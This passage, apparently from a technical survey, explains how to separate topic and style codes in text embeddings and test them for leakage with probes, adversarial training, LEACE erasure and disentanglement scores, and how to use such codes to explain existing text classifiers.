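Paraphrases alone don't guarantee a style code free of topic information. Suppose the topic code holds the topic *t* and the style code holds *s* + *t*, where *s* is the style. The topic code is the same for both paraphrases, and the decoder can recover *s* by subtraction, so reconstruction is perfect even though the style code still contains the topic.

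Texts that share a style but differ in topic can rule out a code that mixes the two. If one author writes a crime story (*t* = 1) and a romance (*t* = −1) in equally terse prose (*s* = 1), a code equal to *s* is 1 for both texts, while a code equal to *s* + *t* is 2 for the crime story and 0 for the romance. Man and colleagues train EAVAE on pairs of texts by the same author, which are a rough substitute for pairs with the same style. However, an author may write longer sentences about politics than about theatre, or mention theatre in everything. Training would then tend to leave sentence length out of the style code in the first case and include theatre in the second.

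*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, by Wibisono and Wang, describes a separation method that uses both kinds of pair. They designed it to find which changes in wording would improve an outcome, such as enrolment in a course. The user declares what must stay fixed, and everything else counts as style. The method combines four losses. The first three appeared earlier: a reconstruction loss for the text's embedding, a content loss (how much the content code changes with style) and a style loss (how much the style code changes with content). The fourth, the independence-of-support loss, measures whether any content code can occur with any style code.

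The theorem mentioned earlier, their Proposition 5, needs only the first three losses. Zero content loss means the content code can't depend on style, and zero style loss means the style code can't depend on content. Zero reconstruction loss ensures that neither code has lost information. If two topics had the same content code, for instance, the decoder would produce the same embedding for both whenever their styles matched. Any two solutions for which all three losses are zero therefore differ only by a relabelling within each code.

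Leaving out any of these losses breaks the argument. Without the reconstruction loss, the codes can discard information. Without the content loss, style can leak into the content code, and without the style loss, content can leak into the style code. (The paper's text swaps the last two failures, which contradicts its own definitions.)

The fourth loss is less strict than the theorem's assumption of independence, because it requires only that every combination of content and style be possible. To estimate it, Wibisono and Wang combine the content code of one text with the style code of another and measure the distance to the nearest real text's codes. The largest such distance is the loss. A corpus in which 10% of romances are terse could have a low loss even though genre and style are strongly correlated, but a corpus with no terse romances would have a high one.

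Wibisono and Wang tested the method on short artificial reviews with two independent properties: whether the item was food or drink, and whether the adjectives were positive or negative. They treated the item as content and the adjectives as style. A probe could identify food or drink from two published style embeddings with 96% and 97% accuracy, even though those embeddings were meant to capture style. With the new method, the probe's accuracy was:

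| | Food or drink | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content code | 100% | 53% |
| Style code | 52% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the separation was nearly perfect. The example is very easy, though, since each property has only two values and every combination is equally common. The theorem also requires losses of exactly zero, which real training doesn't reach, and it doesn't limit the leakage when the losses are small.

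### Several collections instead of pairs

Matched pairs are often unavailable, so some theorems instead use texts from several domains, such as different newspapers or forums, each with its own typical style. The researcher knows which domain each text came from but not which texts correspond to each other.

The main idea is to look for a variable whose distribution is the same in every domain. Suppose *t* has the same distribution in two forums, but *s* averages −1 in one and 1 in the other. Then *u* averages −0.71 in the first and 0.71 in the second, so it can't be the shared content. Matching distributions rules out the rotation, but not a style code that holds *s* + *t*.

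*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) assumes that content and style are independent, which rules out the code *s* + *t* because it is correlated with *t*. It also assumes that content has the same distribution in every domain and that the distribution of style differs enough between domains. Under these assumptions, two domains can be enough. Some earlier results required at least 2*d* + 1 domains for a style code of *d* numbers, so a code of eight numbers would need at least 17.

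Shrestha and Fu also remove the need to know the code sizes. If the codes are larger than necessary, a model can store the whole text in the style code and make the content code constant. This satisfies the other conditions because a constant has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of every other variable. To prevent this, they choose the solution whose style code uses the fewest dimensions.

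Few text collections meet these assumptions. Restaurant reviews and film reviews differ in topic as well as style. The method treats whatever differs between domains as style, so the style code would include whether a review is about food or film. Translations of the Bible are a better fit, as long as they all cover the same passages.

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires a slight change in content and a slight change in style to move the data in perpendicular directions, rather than requiring content and style to be independent. Formal prose can therefore be more common in legal texts, for example, as long as changing the subject and changing the formality have separate effects.

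Suppose we describe a text by its number of legal terms, its number of contractions and its average word length. If a change of topic moves these by (1, 0, 1) and a change of style moves them by (0, 1, 0), the two directions are perpendicular. If the change of style also makes the words longer, its direction becomes (0, 1, 1) and the angle between them falls to 60 degrees. Timilsina and colleagues show that the content code is still recoverable in this case, but the style code may contain traces of content. Their upper bound on these traces grows with the sine of the angle's difference from 90 degrees. Here the difference is 30 degrees, so the sine is 0.5.

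Law and formality often affect the same words, so we should expect some leakage in text. We also can't change a word by an infinitesimal amount. We could apply the condition to embeddings instead, but whether two changes are perpendicular would then depend on the embedding. The theorem would still require content to have the same distribution in every domain.

In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) drop that requirement and also let style depend on content. They work with text, and note that a positive review is likely to say "tasty" about food but "thrilling" about a film. Their main assumption is that each style factor affects fewer parts of the text than each content factor. Recovering the style code also requires that no content factor affects every part that a style factor affects, or the reverse. Their theorem doesn't need several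 domains, although their model uses them.

They trained this model without sentiment labels on reviews of films, restaurants and products, and on a small set of news texts. They treated sentiment as style and tried to reverse it, though they still needed some examples with the desired sentiment to choose the new style code. The table shows how the results changed as they added parts to the model. Overlap measures how many word sequences the original and new sentences share, scored out of 100.

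| Model | Films: sentiment changed | Films: overlap | Restaurants: sentiment changed | Restaurants: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.2% | 49.8 | 14.5% | 51.5 |
| Style can depend on content | 28.7% | 39.6 | 22.1% | 49.0 |
| Plus fewer effects of style | 21.6% | 56.6 | 13.2% | 56.3 |
| Plus less shared influence | 30.2% | 52.0 | 33.7% | 49.1 |
| Full model | 32.4% | 45.1 | 34.3% | 50.1 |

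Overlap rose after Yan and colleagues limited the effects of style, which they interpret as evidence for their theorem. But fewer sentences changed sentiment at that stage, so overlap may have risen because the model was altering less. Even the full model reversed the sentiment of only about a third of the sentences. A model trained with sentiment labels reached 82.0% on restaurant reviews, although with less overlap (32.1).

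The assumption is plausible for sentiment, which often depends on a few adjectives. It is less plausible for an author's style, which affects function words, punctuation and sentence length throughout a text, while a few nouns may reveal the topic. If every topic factor affected fewer parts of the text than every style factor, the theorem would apply with topic and style swapped, and the code labelled "style" would hold the topic.

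### The training data define style

A model trained with the right losses can still learn an unhelpful kind of style. In another experiment, Wibisono and Wang had a language model write two variants of each of 20,000 news headlines. One variant kept the content and changed the style, while the other kept the grammatical structure but changed the subject to university life, without reusing any nouns, verbs or adjectives.

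The headlines could be reconstructed well from their codes, but the style code mostly captured grammatical structure, because structure was the main thing that headlines paired as having the same style were certain to share. Combining one headline's content code with another's style code often produced nonsense. For instance, a headline about West Australians and their lettuce became "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians."

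The training pairs also determine whether sentiment is stored in the style code or the content code. In the food and drink reviews, positive and negative adjectives counted as style. For a set of restaurant reviews, Wibisono and Wang instead made same-style pairs by changing the restaurant, the dish and the sentiment while keeping the grammatical structure, so the style code had to exclude sentiment. When they rewrote ten of these reviews in 100 different styles each, nine of the ten kept their original sentiment on average, although it often became weaker. The same method had therefore stored sentiment mostly in the content code for this dataset.

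The theorems therefore show only that a decision based on the style code depends on whatever the training data defined as style, which may differ from what the code's name suggests. An auditor can choose that definition by choosing the training pairs, but has to check that the pairs follow it. For example, if the paraphrases never change the punctuation, punctuation can end up in the topic code, and a classifier that relies on commas will seem to decide by topic.

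## How can one tell whether the two codes are really separate?

In practice, training never brings the losses to exactly zero, so some topic information may remain in the style code and some style information in the topic code. The usual way to check for this is a leakage test, which measures whether one code can predict the factor that belongs in the other.

### The leakage test

The auditor freezes the encoder, computes the codes of a set of labelled texts, and trains two new probes, one to predict topic from the style code alone and the other to predict style from the topic code. The auditor then tests both probes on texts that weren't used to train them.

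A probe's accuracy should be compared with chance, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and with the accuracy of a probe trained on the raw text. Suppose 60% of the stories are about crime, and a probe on the raw text identifies the topic 95% of the time. A probe on the style code that scores 61% has found almost no topic information, while one that scores 90% has found most of it. But if the raw-text probe also scores 61%, the test is uninformative, because that kind of probe can't detect the topic even in the raw text.

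A small test set can fail to reveal leakage. When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 test texts and 0.5 with 10,000. A style code that contains no information also passes the test, so the auditor should check that the code still predicts style.

### Adversarial training can hide information without removing it

The adversary's accuracy during training is not a reliable test of whether the two codes are separate. The adversary is a classifier trained to detect the wrong factor in a code, and Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the factor can remain even when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance.

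Elazar and Goldberg trained small recurrent networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. During training, an adversary pushed the encoder to remove information about the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were based on dialect (African-American or Standard American English), so removing race meant removing a feature of style. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the adversary. Guessing would score 50%.

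| Task, and attribute to remove | Classifier trained on the tweets | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended within four points of 50% in every case. For gender, it reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing only from 10.1 points to 8.5. The attacker for race and sentiment did even better on tweets not used in the adversarial training, with 59.7% accuracy.

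Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn to predict sentiment. Tripling the adversary's weight raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%. Part of the leakage came from rare words, which probably received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group. Such leakage could be a particular problem for topic, since names and technical terms are often rare and reveal the subject.

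Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, found a much larger gap. They trained an existing style-transfer model whose adversary was supposed to remove sentiment from the content code, then trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on that code.

| Weight of the adversarial loss | Adversary's accuracy | Accuracy of the classifier trained afterwards |
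|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

A classifier trained on the texts themselves scored 97.7%. With an adversarial weight of 0.1, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, but a later classifier could still predict sentiment from the code as well as it could without adversarial training. The two accuracies aren't perfectly comparable, because the adversary's was measured on training data and the later classifier's on test data. But classifiers usually do better on their training data, so this difference probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

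The gap probably arises because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. The encoder can lower the adversary's accuracy by moving sentiment into a form that the adversary hasn't yet learned to recognise. A classifier trained afterwards doesn't face this problem because the encoder no longer changes.

Subramanian and colleagues then built a model with no adversary, in which the decoder learns to overwrite the original sentiment with the requested one. It produced better rewrites than the models that tried to separate the codes. Successful rewriting is therefore poor evidence that a model's codes are separate.

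### Estimating the dependence more accurately

Both adversarial results date from 2018 and concern small recurrent networks. Later methods have reduced leakage further, although researchers still have to check them with new probes. One approach is to improve the estimate of mutual information that the encoder learns to reduce. Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, use the upper bound

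I(z;y) ≤ E[−log q̄(y)] + E[log q(y|z)] + KL(p(z,y)‖p(z)q(y|z)),

where *z* is the code, *y* is the label it shouldn't reveal, q(y|z) is a classifier's estimate, and q̄(y) is the classifier's average prediction over all codes. The KL term corrects for the classifier's errors.

In the earlier example, two variables each have two equally common values and match in 90% of texts. Their mutual information is 0.37 nats, but the bound that Cheng and colleagues used gives zero if the network always predicts 50%. In the new bound, the terms that contain only the classifier's predictions also cancel (0.69 − 0.69), but the KL term is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The new bound therefore equals the mutual information even with an uninformative classifier.

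The KL term depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown, so Colombo and colleagues train another network to estimate the ratio between the true probabilities and the classifier's. If this network also fails to detect the match, it estimates a ratio of 1 and the correction disappears. They therefore call the result a surrogate instead of a bound.

In practice the correction helped. On the tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, a classifier trained afterwards could predict the author's race no better than chance, while accuracy on the mention task fell by about 5%. With the older bound, either the later classifier still scored around 60% or the code lost most of what the main task needed. In style transfer, however, codes that were better separated preserved content less well, so an auditor who wants a topic code free of style may have to accept one that omits part of the topic.

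### Linear erasure

Another approach edits the codes after training. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a formula for removing a labelled property from an embedding with a mathematical guarantee. It relies on an equivalence: a linear probe can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when every class has the same mean embedding. To remove topic from a style code, it is therefore enough to make the average code the same for every topic. The formula is

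r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

*W* rescales the embedding so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *P* keeps only the directions correlated with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result changes the embedding less, in average squared distance, than any other linear edit that removes the correlation. The iterative method that Elazar and colleagues used for BERT removes far more. When the LEACE researchers repeated that experiment for parts of speech, 20 rounds of it deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17.

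LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Suppose a style code is a single number, which is 0 for every romance and either −1 or 1, equally often, for crime stories. The average is 0 for both genres, so the code meets LEACE's condition, but a probe that checks the distance from 0 identifies the genre every time. If the genres are equally common, even a simple cut-off at 0.5 classifies 75% of the stories correctly, because the guarantee concerns average loss, not accuracy. The guarantee also applies only to the texts used to compute the formula, so new texts may show some linear leakage.

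Newer methods try to remove nonlinear traces too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove a property gradually and measure how much useful information the embedding loses. Embeddings from more capable models lost less, which they attribute to better separation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees. It derives a stronger guarantee for codes that allow reconstruction and are independent of the property, though training still has to achieve that independence.

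The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe while leaving the rest of the embedding intact, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could hold the topic in encrypted form. A probe's failure to recover the topic is therefore evidence only about probes of similar power, so an auditor should try several kinds.

### When topic and style are correlated

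Comparing a probe's accuracy with chance can also mislead when topic and style are correlated in the corpus, because even a perfect style code then predicts topic. Suppose half the stories are about crime and half are romances, and 90% of the crime stories but only 10% of the romances are terse. A probe can then predict the genre with 90% accuracy from a style code that is 1 for terse prose and 0 for florid prose, without any leakage.

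He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this kind of inference imputation and show how much of it to expect. With two styles and two topics, the highest AUROC that a probe for topic can reach from style alone is

½ + |β|/2,

where β is the difference between the two topics in how common a style is. Here β = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the limit is 0.9. A higher score would show that the code contains information about topic beyond what style reveals, but a lower score doesn't rule this out.

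Removing the correlation can make matters worse. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, the style number above and a topic number that is 1 for crime and 0 for romance. Applying LEACE to remove topic makes the topic number constant, but it also shifts the style number:

| Story | Share of corpus | Style number before | Style number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse crime story | 45% | 1 | 0.6 |
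| Florid crime story | 5% | 0 | −0.4 |
| Terse romance | 5% | 1 | 1.4 |
| Florid romance | 45% | 0 | 0.4 |

The average is now 0.5 for both genres, so a trained linear probe does no better than chance. But all four kinds of story have different values, and a more flexible probe can identify the genre every time. Deleting the topic number instead would have left a clean style code. An auditor who checked only whether a linear probe was at chance would have preferred the wrong code.

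He et al. prove that if topic and style are correlated and a linear probe can still detect style in the code, the average code can't be the same for both topics across the whole corpus and also within each style.

Their experiments are on images. In one, embeddings of chest X-rays were meant to support the diagnosis of a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE was applied, a classifier trained to detect the tube did worse than one given only the diagnosis, so a standard check would have found no leakage. However, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A result in the LEACE paper may have a similar cause. Erasing gender from embeddings of biographies reduced the difference between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier raised it to 0.158.

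If style predicts topic in the corpus, the probe for topic can be run separately on terse and florid texts. Style no longer predicts topic within each group, so the probe's accuracy can be compared with chance. Elazar and Goldberg instead balanced the attacker's data so that sentiment didn't predict the author's gender. Neither method works if the corpus lacks some combination of topic and style, such as terse romances.

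### How style embeddings perform without topic shortcuts

Beyond testing what a code contains, as leakage tests do, a benchmark can show how much topic affects the code's use. The STEB benchmark for style embeddings, published in June 2026, draws on 96 datasets. In its retrieval task, a model searches a large collection for other texts by the same author, and topic can help. The score is 100 times the average of 1/rank, so a model that always ranked the right text fourth would score 25. In its verification tasks, a model judges whether two texts have the same author. Topic helps in the easy version of these tasks but not in the hard one. The score is the AUROC times 100, so guessing gives 50. In the matching task, a model has to pair texts by style despite a distractor on the same topic.

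| Embedding | Retrieval | Verification, easy | Verification, hard | Matching with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | 77.6 | 86.6 | 61.2 | 19.8 |
| STAR | 67.0 | 88.4 | 58.3 | 23.9 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 44.0 |
| CISR | 45.9 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 33.8 |

STAR and LUAR-CRUD learned to place texts by the same author close together, whatever their topics. CISR and StyleDistance learned to ignore content, which CISR did by training on texts by the same author on different topics. The embeddings that retain topic score highest where author and topic are correlated, while those trained to ignore it score highest where topic doesn't help. STAR loses 30 points between the easy and hard versions, and CISR loses 14.

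On the hard version, though, StyleDistance is only one point ahead of LUAR-CRUD, and even CISR's 65.6 is closer to guessing than to a perfect score. Rivera Soto and colleagues warn that StyleDistance was trained on two of the eleven datasets used to measure independence from content. Without those two, its advantage over CISR on that measure shrinks to about two points.

An embedding that does well without relying on topic may still contain topic information. The probe in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* could almost always distinguish food from drink in two published style embeddings, StyleDistance and CISR. This is compatible with the STEB results because STEB's verification and retrieval tasks compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest differences, while a probe can also use small ones. For example, if style sets one number to 1 or −1 and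 topic sets another to 0.1 or −0.1, two texts with the same style and opposite topics have a similarity of 0.98, but a probe can still identify the topic perfectly from the second number.

### Disentanglement scores

Researchers often summarise separation in a single score, especially for simulated data and images whose factors they know. The mutual information gap, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with their analysis of the KL term, checks whether each factor is stored in one number of the code. For a factor *v*, it is

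[I(z₁;v) − I(z₂;v)]/H(v),

where z₁ is the number that tells us most about the factor and z₂ is the runner-up. If topic has an entropy of 1 bit and these numbers carry 0.9 and 0.2 bits about it, the gap is 0.7. The final score is the average over all factors.

The mutual information gap is a poor measure of separation between two codes. If two numbers in the topic code reveal the topic equally well, the gap for topic is zero even if the style code contains no information about topic. The score can also be perfect when the factors are completely mixed. This happens if a single number takes four values, one for each combination of two topics and two styles, and the other numbers are noise. An auditor could instead treat each code as a unit and compare how much the topic code and the style code reveal about topic.

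Another set of scores measures disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). The scores are based on a model that predicts each factor from the whole representation, and on how important each number in the representation is for each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each number matters for only one factor, completeness is high if each factor depends on only one number, and informativeness is high if the predictions are accurate. If 90% of a number's importance is for topic and 10% is for style, its disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of that split in bits, or 0.53.

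DCI can miss leakage because its prediction model takes both codes as input. If the topic code reveals the topic perfectly and the style code contains a copy of that information, the model may use only the topic code and give the copy no importance. A leakage probe given only the style code would find the copy. DCI scores also depend on the prediction model, since a linear model will miss anything stored nonlinearly.

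### From a clean code to a faithful explanation

None of these measures shows how much a leak matters to the classifier under audit. Under the earlier rule logit = 2*t* + *s*, a text with *t* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5 has a logit of 1.1. Reversing the style gives 0.1 and reversing the topic gives −0.1, so the decision is topic-driven. But if the style code leaks slightly, so that reversing it also lowers *t* from 0.3 to 0.2, the logit becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The label then flips, and the decision seems to depend on both topic and style. The same leak would have no effect on a classifier that ignores topic. The amount of leakage an auditor can tolerate therefore depends on the classifier and on how close the decision is to the boundary.

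The absence of leakage doesn't show that the classifier uses what a code contains, either. When the LEACE researchers erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, its word predictions worsened most at layer 11, even though linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. Detecting a property in a separately trained topic or style code is even weaker evidence that the classifier under audit uses that property, because the classifier never receives the code as input.

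## How can the codes explain a classifier that already exists?

A classifier under audit takes text as input, so explaining its decisions with codes requires a decoder to turn them into text. The auditor changes a code, decodes it into a new text, and checks whether the classifier's label changes. Some methods train the codes on the classifier's output, so that a few numbers in the code control its decisions. Others train topic and style codes without the classifier and then swap them between texts.

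### Training codes on the classifier's output

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a VAE to explain a fixed classifier. Its code has *K* numbers, α, that should control the classifier's output, and *L* numbers, β, that only need to help model the data. Training maximises

C(α, Y) + λ D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)),

where *Y* is the classifier's output, *g* is the decoder and *X* is the data. C measures how strongly α influences the output. D measures how closely decoded examples resemble real ones, and for a VAE it is the evidence lower bound. Without D, the decoder could make α very influential by producing examples that never occur. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, learns nothing useful from hearing that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

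C is the information flow from α to *Y*, a version of mutual information for interventions. To estimate it, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues set α to a value, draw many values of β at random, decode each combination, and average the classifier's probabilities. They then repeat this for other values of α. Because α and β are independent in this model, the information flow equals the ordinary mutual information,

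C = I(α;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|α).

Suppose topic *t* and style *s* in the earlier rule, logit = 2*t* + *s*, are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1. When *t* = 1, the probability of "Doyle" is 95% or 73%, depending on the style, and averages 84%. When *t* = −1, it averages 16%. Knowing the topic reduces the uncertainty about the output from 1 bit to 0.63, so the information flow from topic is 0.37 bits. For style, the averages are 61% and 39%, and the flow is 0.04 bits.

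This measure can miss cues that work only in combination. Under the rule logit = *t* × *s*, the average probability is 50% for both topics and both styles, so the information flow from each code is zero, although reversing either one flips every label. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also describe a conditional version, I(α;Y|β), which measures the influence of α with β held fixed. It gives 0.16 bits for both topic and style, so an auditor who measures one code at a time should use this version.

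The method requires choosing *K*, *L* and λ, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do in three steps:

1. Set *K* to 0, train on D alone, and increase *L* until D stops improving. This gives the total number of factors needed to model the data.
2. Turn one β factor into an α factor, then raise λ until D is close to its earlier value.
3. Repeat step 2 until C stops growing, and keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

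For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, this procedure gave one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α turned one digit into the other, while changing β altered features such as thickness and slant but not the label.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues then tested how single factors affect a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats. They encoded each picture, replaced one number in its code with a random draw from the prior, and decoded the result. The classifier's accuracy fell considerably when that number was an α factor and hardly at all when it was a β factor. They also measured accuracy on pictures they had encoded and decoded without replacing a number. An audit of a text classifier needs the same baseline, because decoding alone can change the label the classifier assigns.

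### The causal factors can mix topic and style

This method separates what the classifier uses from what it ignores, which is different from separating topic from style. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier and Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, a single α factor follows the direction in which the score rises fastest. (The proof converts scores to probabilities with a slightly different curve from the one used here.) If *t* and *s* are independent standard Gaussians, the factors for the rule 2*t* + *s* are

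α = (2*t* + *s*)/√5,

β = (2*s* − *t*)/√5.

Increasing α changes topic and style together, in a ratio of two to one. Changing β also changes both, but their effects on the score cancel out. The auditor would learn exactly which changes affect the decision, but not how much of the effect comes from topic.

Allowing two α factors doesn't solve this. Together they contain all the information about *t* and *s*, however the axes are rotated, so the objective has the same value whether the factors separate topic from style or mix them.

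The method would also need some approximation to work on text. Training requires the gradient of the classifier's output, which measures how a tiny change in the input would affect that output, and words can't change by tiny amounts.

### Switches and traversals

Factors can also be hard to interpret when there are more than two labels. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) applied O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method to a classifier of the letters A to F. Lowering the most influential factor turned one D into a B and another D into a C.

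Tran and colleagues' own VAE gives each concept a switch γ, which is 1 or 0, and a separate number α for how the concept looks when it is present. The decoder receives the product γα, so setting γ to 0 removes the concept. Other numbers hold general features such as slant. Training rewards only the influence of the switches. For the letters, the three switches controlled a bottom, a middle and a right stroke. They can explain why the classifier labels an image E: without the bottom stroke it would be an F, without the middle stroke a C, and with a right stroke a B.

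Tran and colleagues allow the switches to be correlated because features of the same class tend to occur together. When they treated the switches as independent, their estimate of influence was sometimes high even though flipping the switches had little effect on the labels. The same could happen with topic and style codes in a corpus with no terse romances, because the estimate would count combinations that never occur.

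They also found that an influential concept can be useless as an explanation. In one run on digits, a switch replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1. To prevent this, they added penalties, one of which favours concepts that change few pixels. The method then found the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. A similar penalty for text would favour topic over style, because style usually affects more of the words.

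*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative adversarial network instead of a VAE. A generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. For each concept, it produces a traversal, which is a series of versions of one picture in which the classifier's score rises step by step. To keep the concepts distinct, another network learns to identify which concept changed between two versions, and training penalises the generator when the changes for different concepts look alike.

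Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on a classifier they had deliberately biased. In its training data, every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe, and nobody else had either. DISSECT found both biases, with one traversal that made the hair blond and another that added a fringe. An earlier method, extended to produce two traversals, found the same change twice.

This is good evidence that DISSECT can find cues nobody has labelled, although Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that it may not find all of them. Two distinct concepts might also both be topical, rather than one being topic and the other style. For a text classifier, one traversal might add detectives and the other corpses. Like the other two methods, DISSECT was demonstrated on images, and its developers leave text to future work.

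### Searching for neighbouring texts

*Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2022) presents XSPELLS, a method that explains a text classifier using only the labels it outputs. XSPELLS encodes the text with a VAE, generates 600 random codes, and keeps the 200 nearest to the text's own code. It then decodes these 200 codes into texts, has the classifier label them, and trains a decision tree to predict the labels from the codes.

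The explanation consists of five exemplars, five counter-exemplars and the most frequent words in each group. Exemplars are neighbours with the same label as the original and in the same branch of the tree. Counter-exemplars have a different label and come from other branches. In Lampridis and colleagues' illustration, the classifier labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate. One exemplar is "stupid red dog" and one counter-exemplar is "lovely brown cat".

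The counter-exemplar changes both the insult and the animal, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. XSPELLS stores the whole text in a single code, and its search doesn't keep topic fixed while style changes.

The tests used five collections of short texts and two VAEs. One VAE was trained on the same texts it was later used to explain, which is the best case. The other, Optimus, was pretrained on Wikipedia and then adapted to each collection using separate texts. The reconstruction error below is 0 when the original and rebuilt texts have the same words in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no words in common. Fidelity is the share of decoded neighbours for which the tree predicts the same label as the classifier, here a random forest.

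| Collection | Error, best case | Error, Optimus | Fidelity, best case | Fidelity, Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| YouTube comments | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Political claims | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Questions | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Fidelity is high even when the decoded texts keep almost none of the original words, because it measures only how well the tree describes the classifier's behaviour on the decoded texts. It does not measure how closely those texts resemble the text being audited.

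Lampridis and colleagues point out that Optimus can keep the meaning while changing the words, but one of their exemplars for the question "What is money made of" was a question about the third-largest city in America. Even keeping the meaning isn't enough for an audit of style, because word choice is part of style. Lampridis and colleagues also report that the tree always gave the original text's code the same label that the classifier gave the text. This is mildly reassuring, but the labels could match for a different reason.

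*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, Gui and He, 2022) builds the explanation into a new classifier, HINT. HINT computes two representations of each sentence, one for its topic and one for the evidence it provides about the label, and a penalty keeps them different. It can explain why it labelled a film review negative by showing, for instance, that the sentences about the acting and the plot are negative. However, the second representation can hold any kind of evidence, so it isn't a style code. The explanations also apply only to HINT's own decisions.

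Some more recent methods for text build new classifiers. *Trace Is In Sentences* (2025) uses interventions to separate the effects of word patterns from those of the relations between sentences, in order to train a new detector of ChatGPT's writing. Both factors are closer to style than to topic. An auditor of an existing classifier can instead train topic and style codes separately and use them to change the classifier's input.

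### Swapping the codes

Code swapping tests the definitions of topic-driven and style-driven decisions directly. The auditor chooses a reference text with a different topic and style, encodes both texts, and decodes all four combinations of their codes. The classifier then scores each result. Suppose it gives these probabilities for the label it gave the original text:

| Topic code from | Style code from | Score |
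|---|---|---|
| Original text | Original text | 0.9 |
| Original text | Reference text | 0.6 |
| Reference text | Original text | 0.3 |
| Reference text | Reference text | 0.2 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, replacing the topic code flips the label, but replacing the style code does not. The decision is therefore topic-driven, at least for this reference text.

The result could change with the reference text, because it depends on the size of the change. Suppose a text has *t* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 under the rule 2*t* + *s*. If the reference texts' *t* and *s* values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, replacing the topic flips the label for 45% of them, while replacing the style never does. An auditor should use many reference texts and report both percentages.

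The auditor can also replace a code gradually. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) does this for images. It moves one picture's class-specific features towards those of another while preserving the features they share, and the classifier's prediction changed consistently along the way. In the example with *t* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, moving the topic towards *t* = −0.9 flips the label after 56% of the distance. The point where the label flips shows how close the decision was, which a complete swap doesn't show.

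### Dividing the score between topic and style

The labels show whether a decision is topic-driven, but not how much each code contributed to the score. In the table, keeping both original codes instead of neither raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide this difference of 0.7 between the codes. They average each code's contribution over the two orders of adding the topic and style codes.

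Adding the original topic raises the score by 0.4 if the style still comes from the reference text (0.6 − 0.2), and by 0.6 if the original style is already in place (0.9 − 0.3). For style the increases are 0.1 (0.3 − 0.2) and 0.3 (0.9 − 0.6). The Shapley values are therefore

topic = (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5,

style = (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2.

They add up to 0.7. The interaction measures how much more the codes contribute together than separately:

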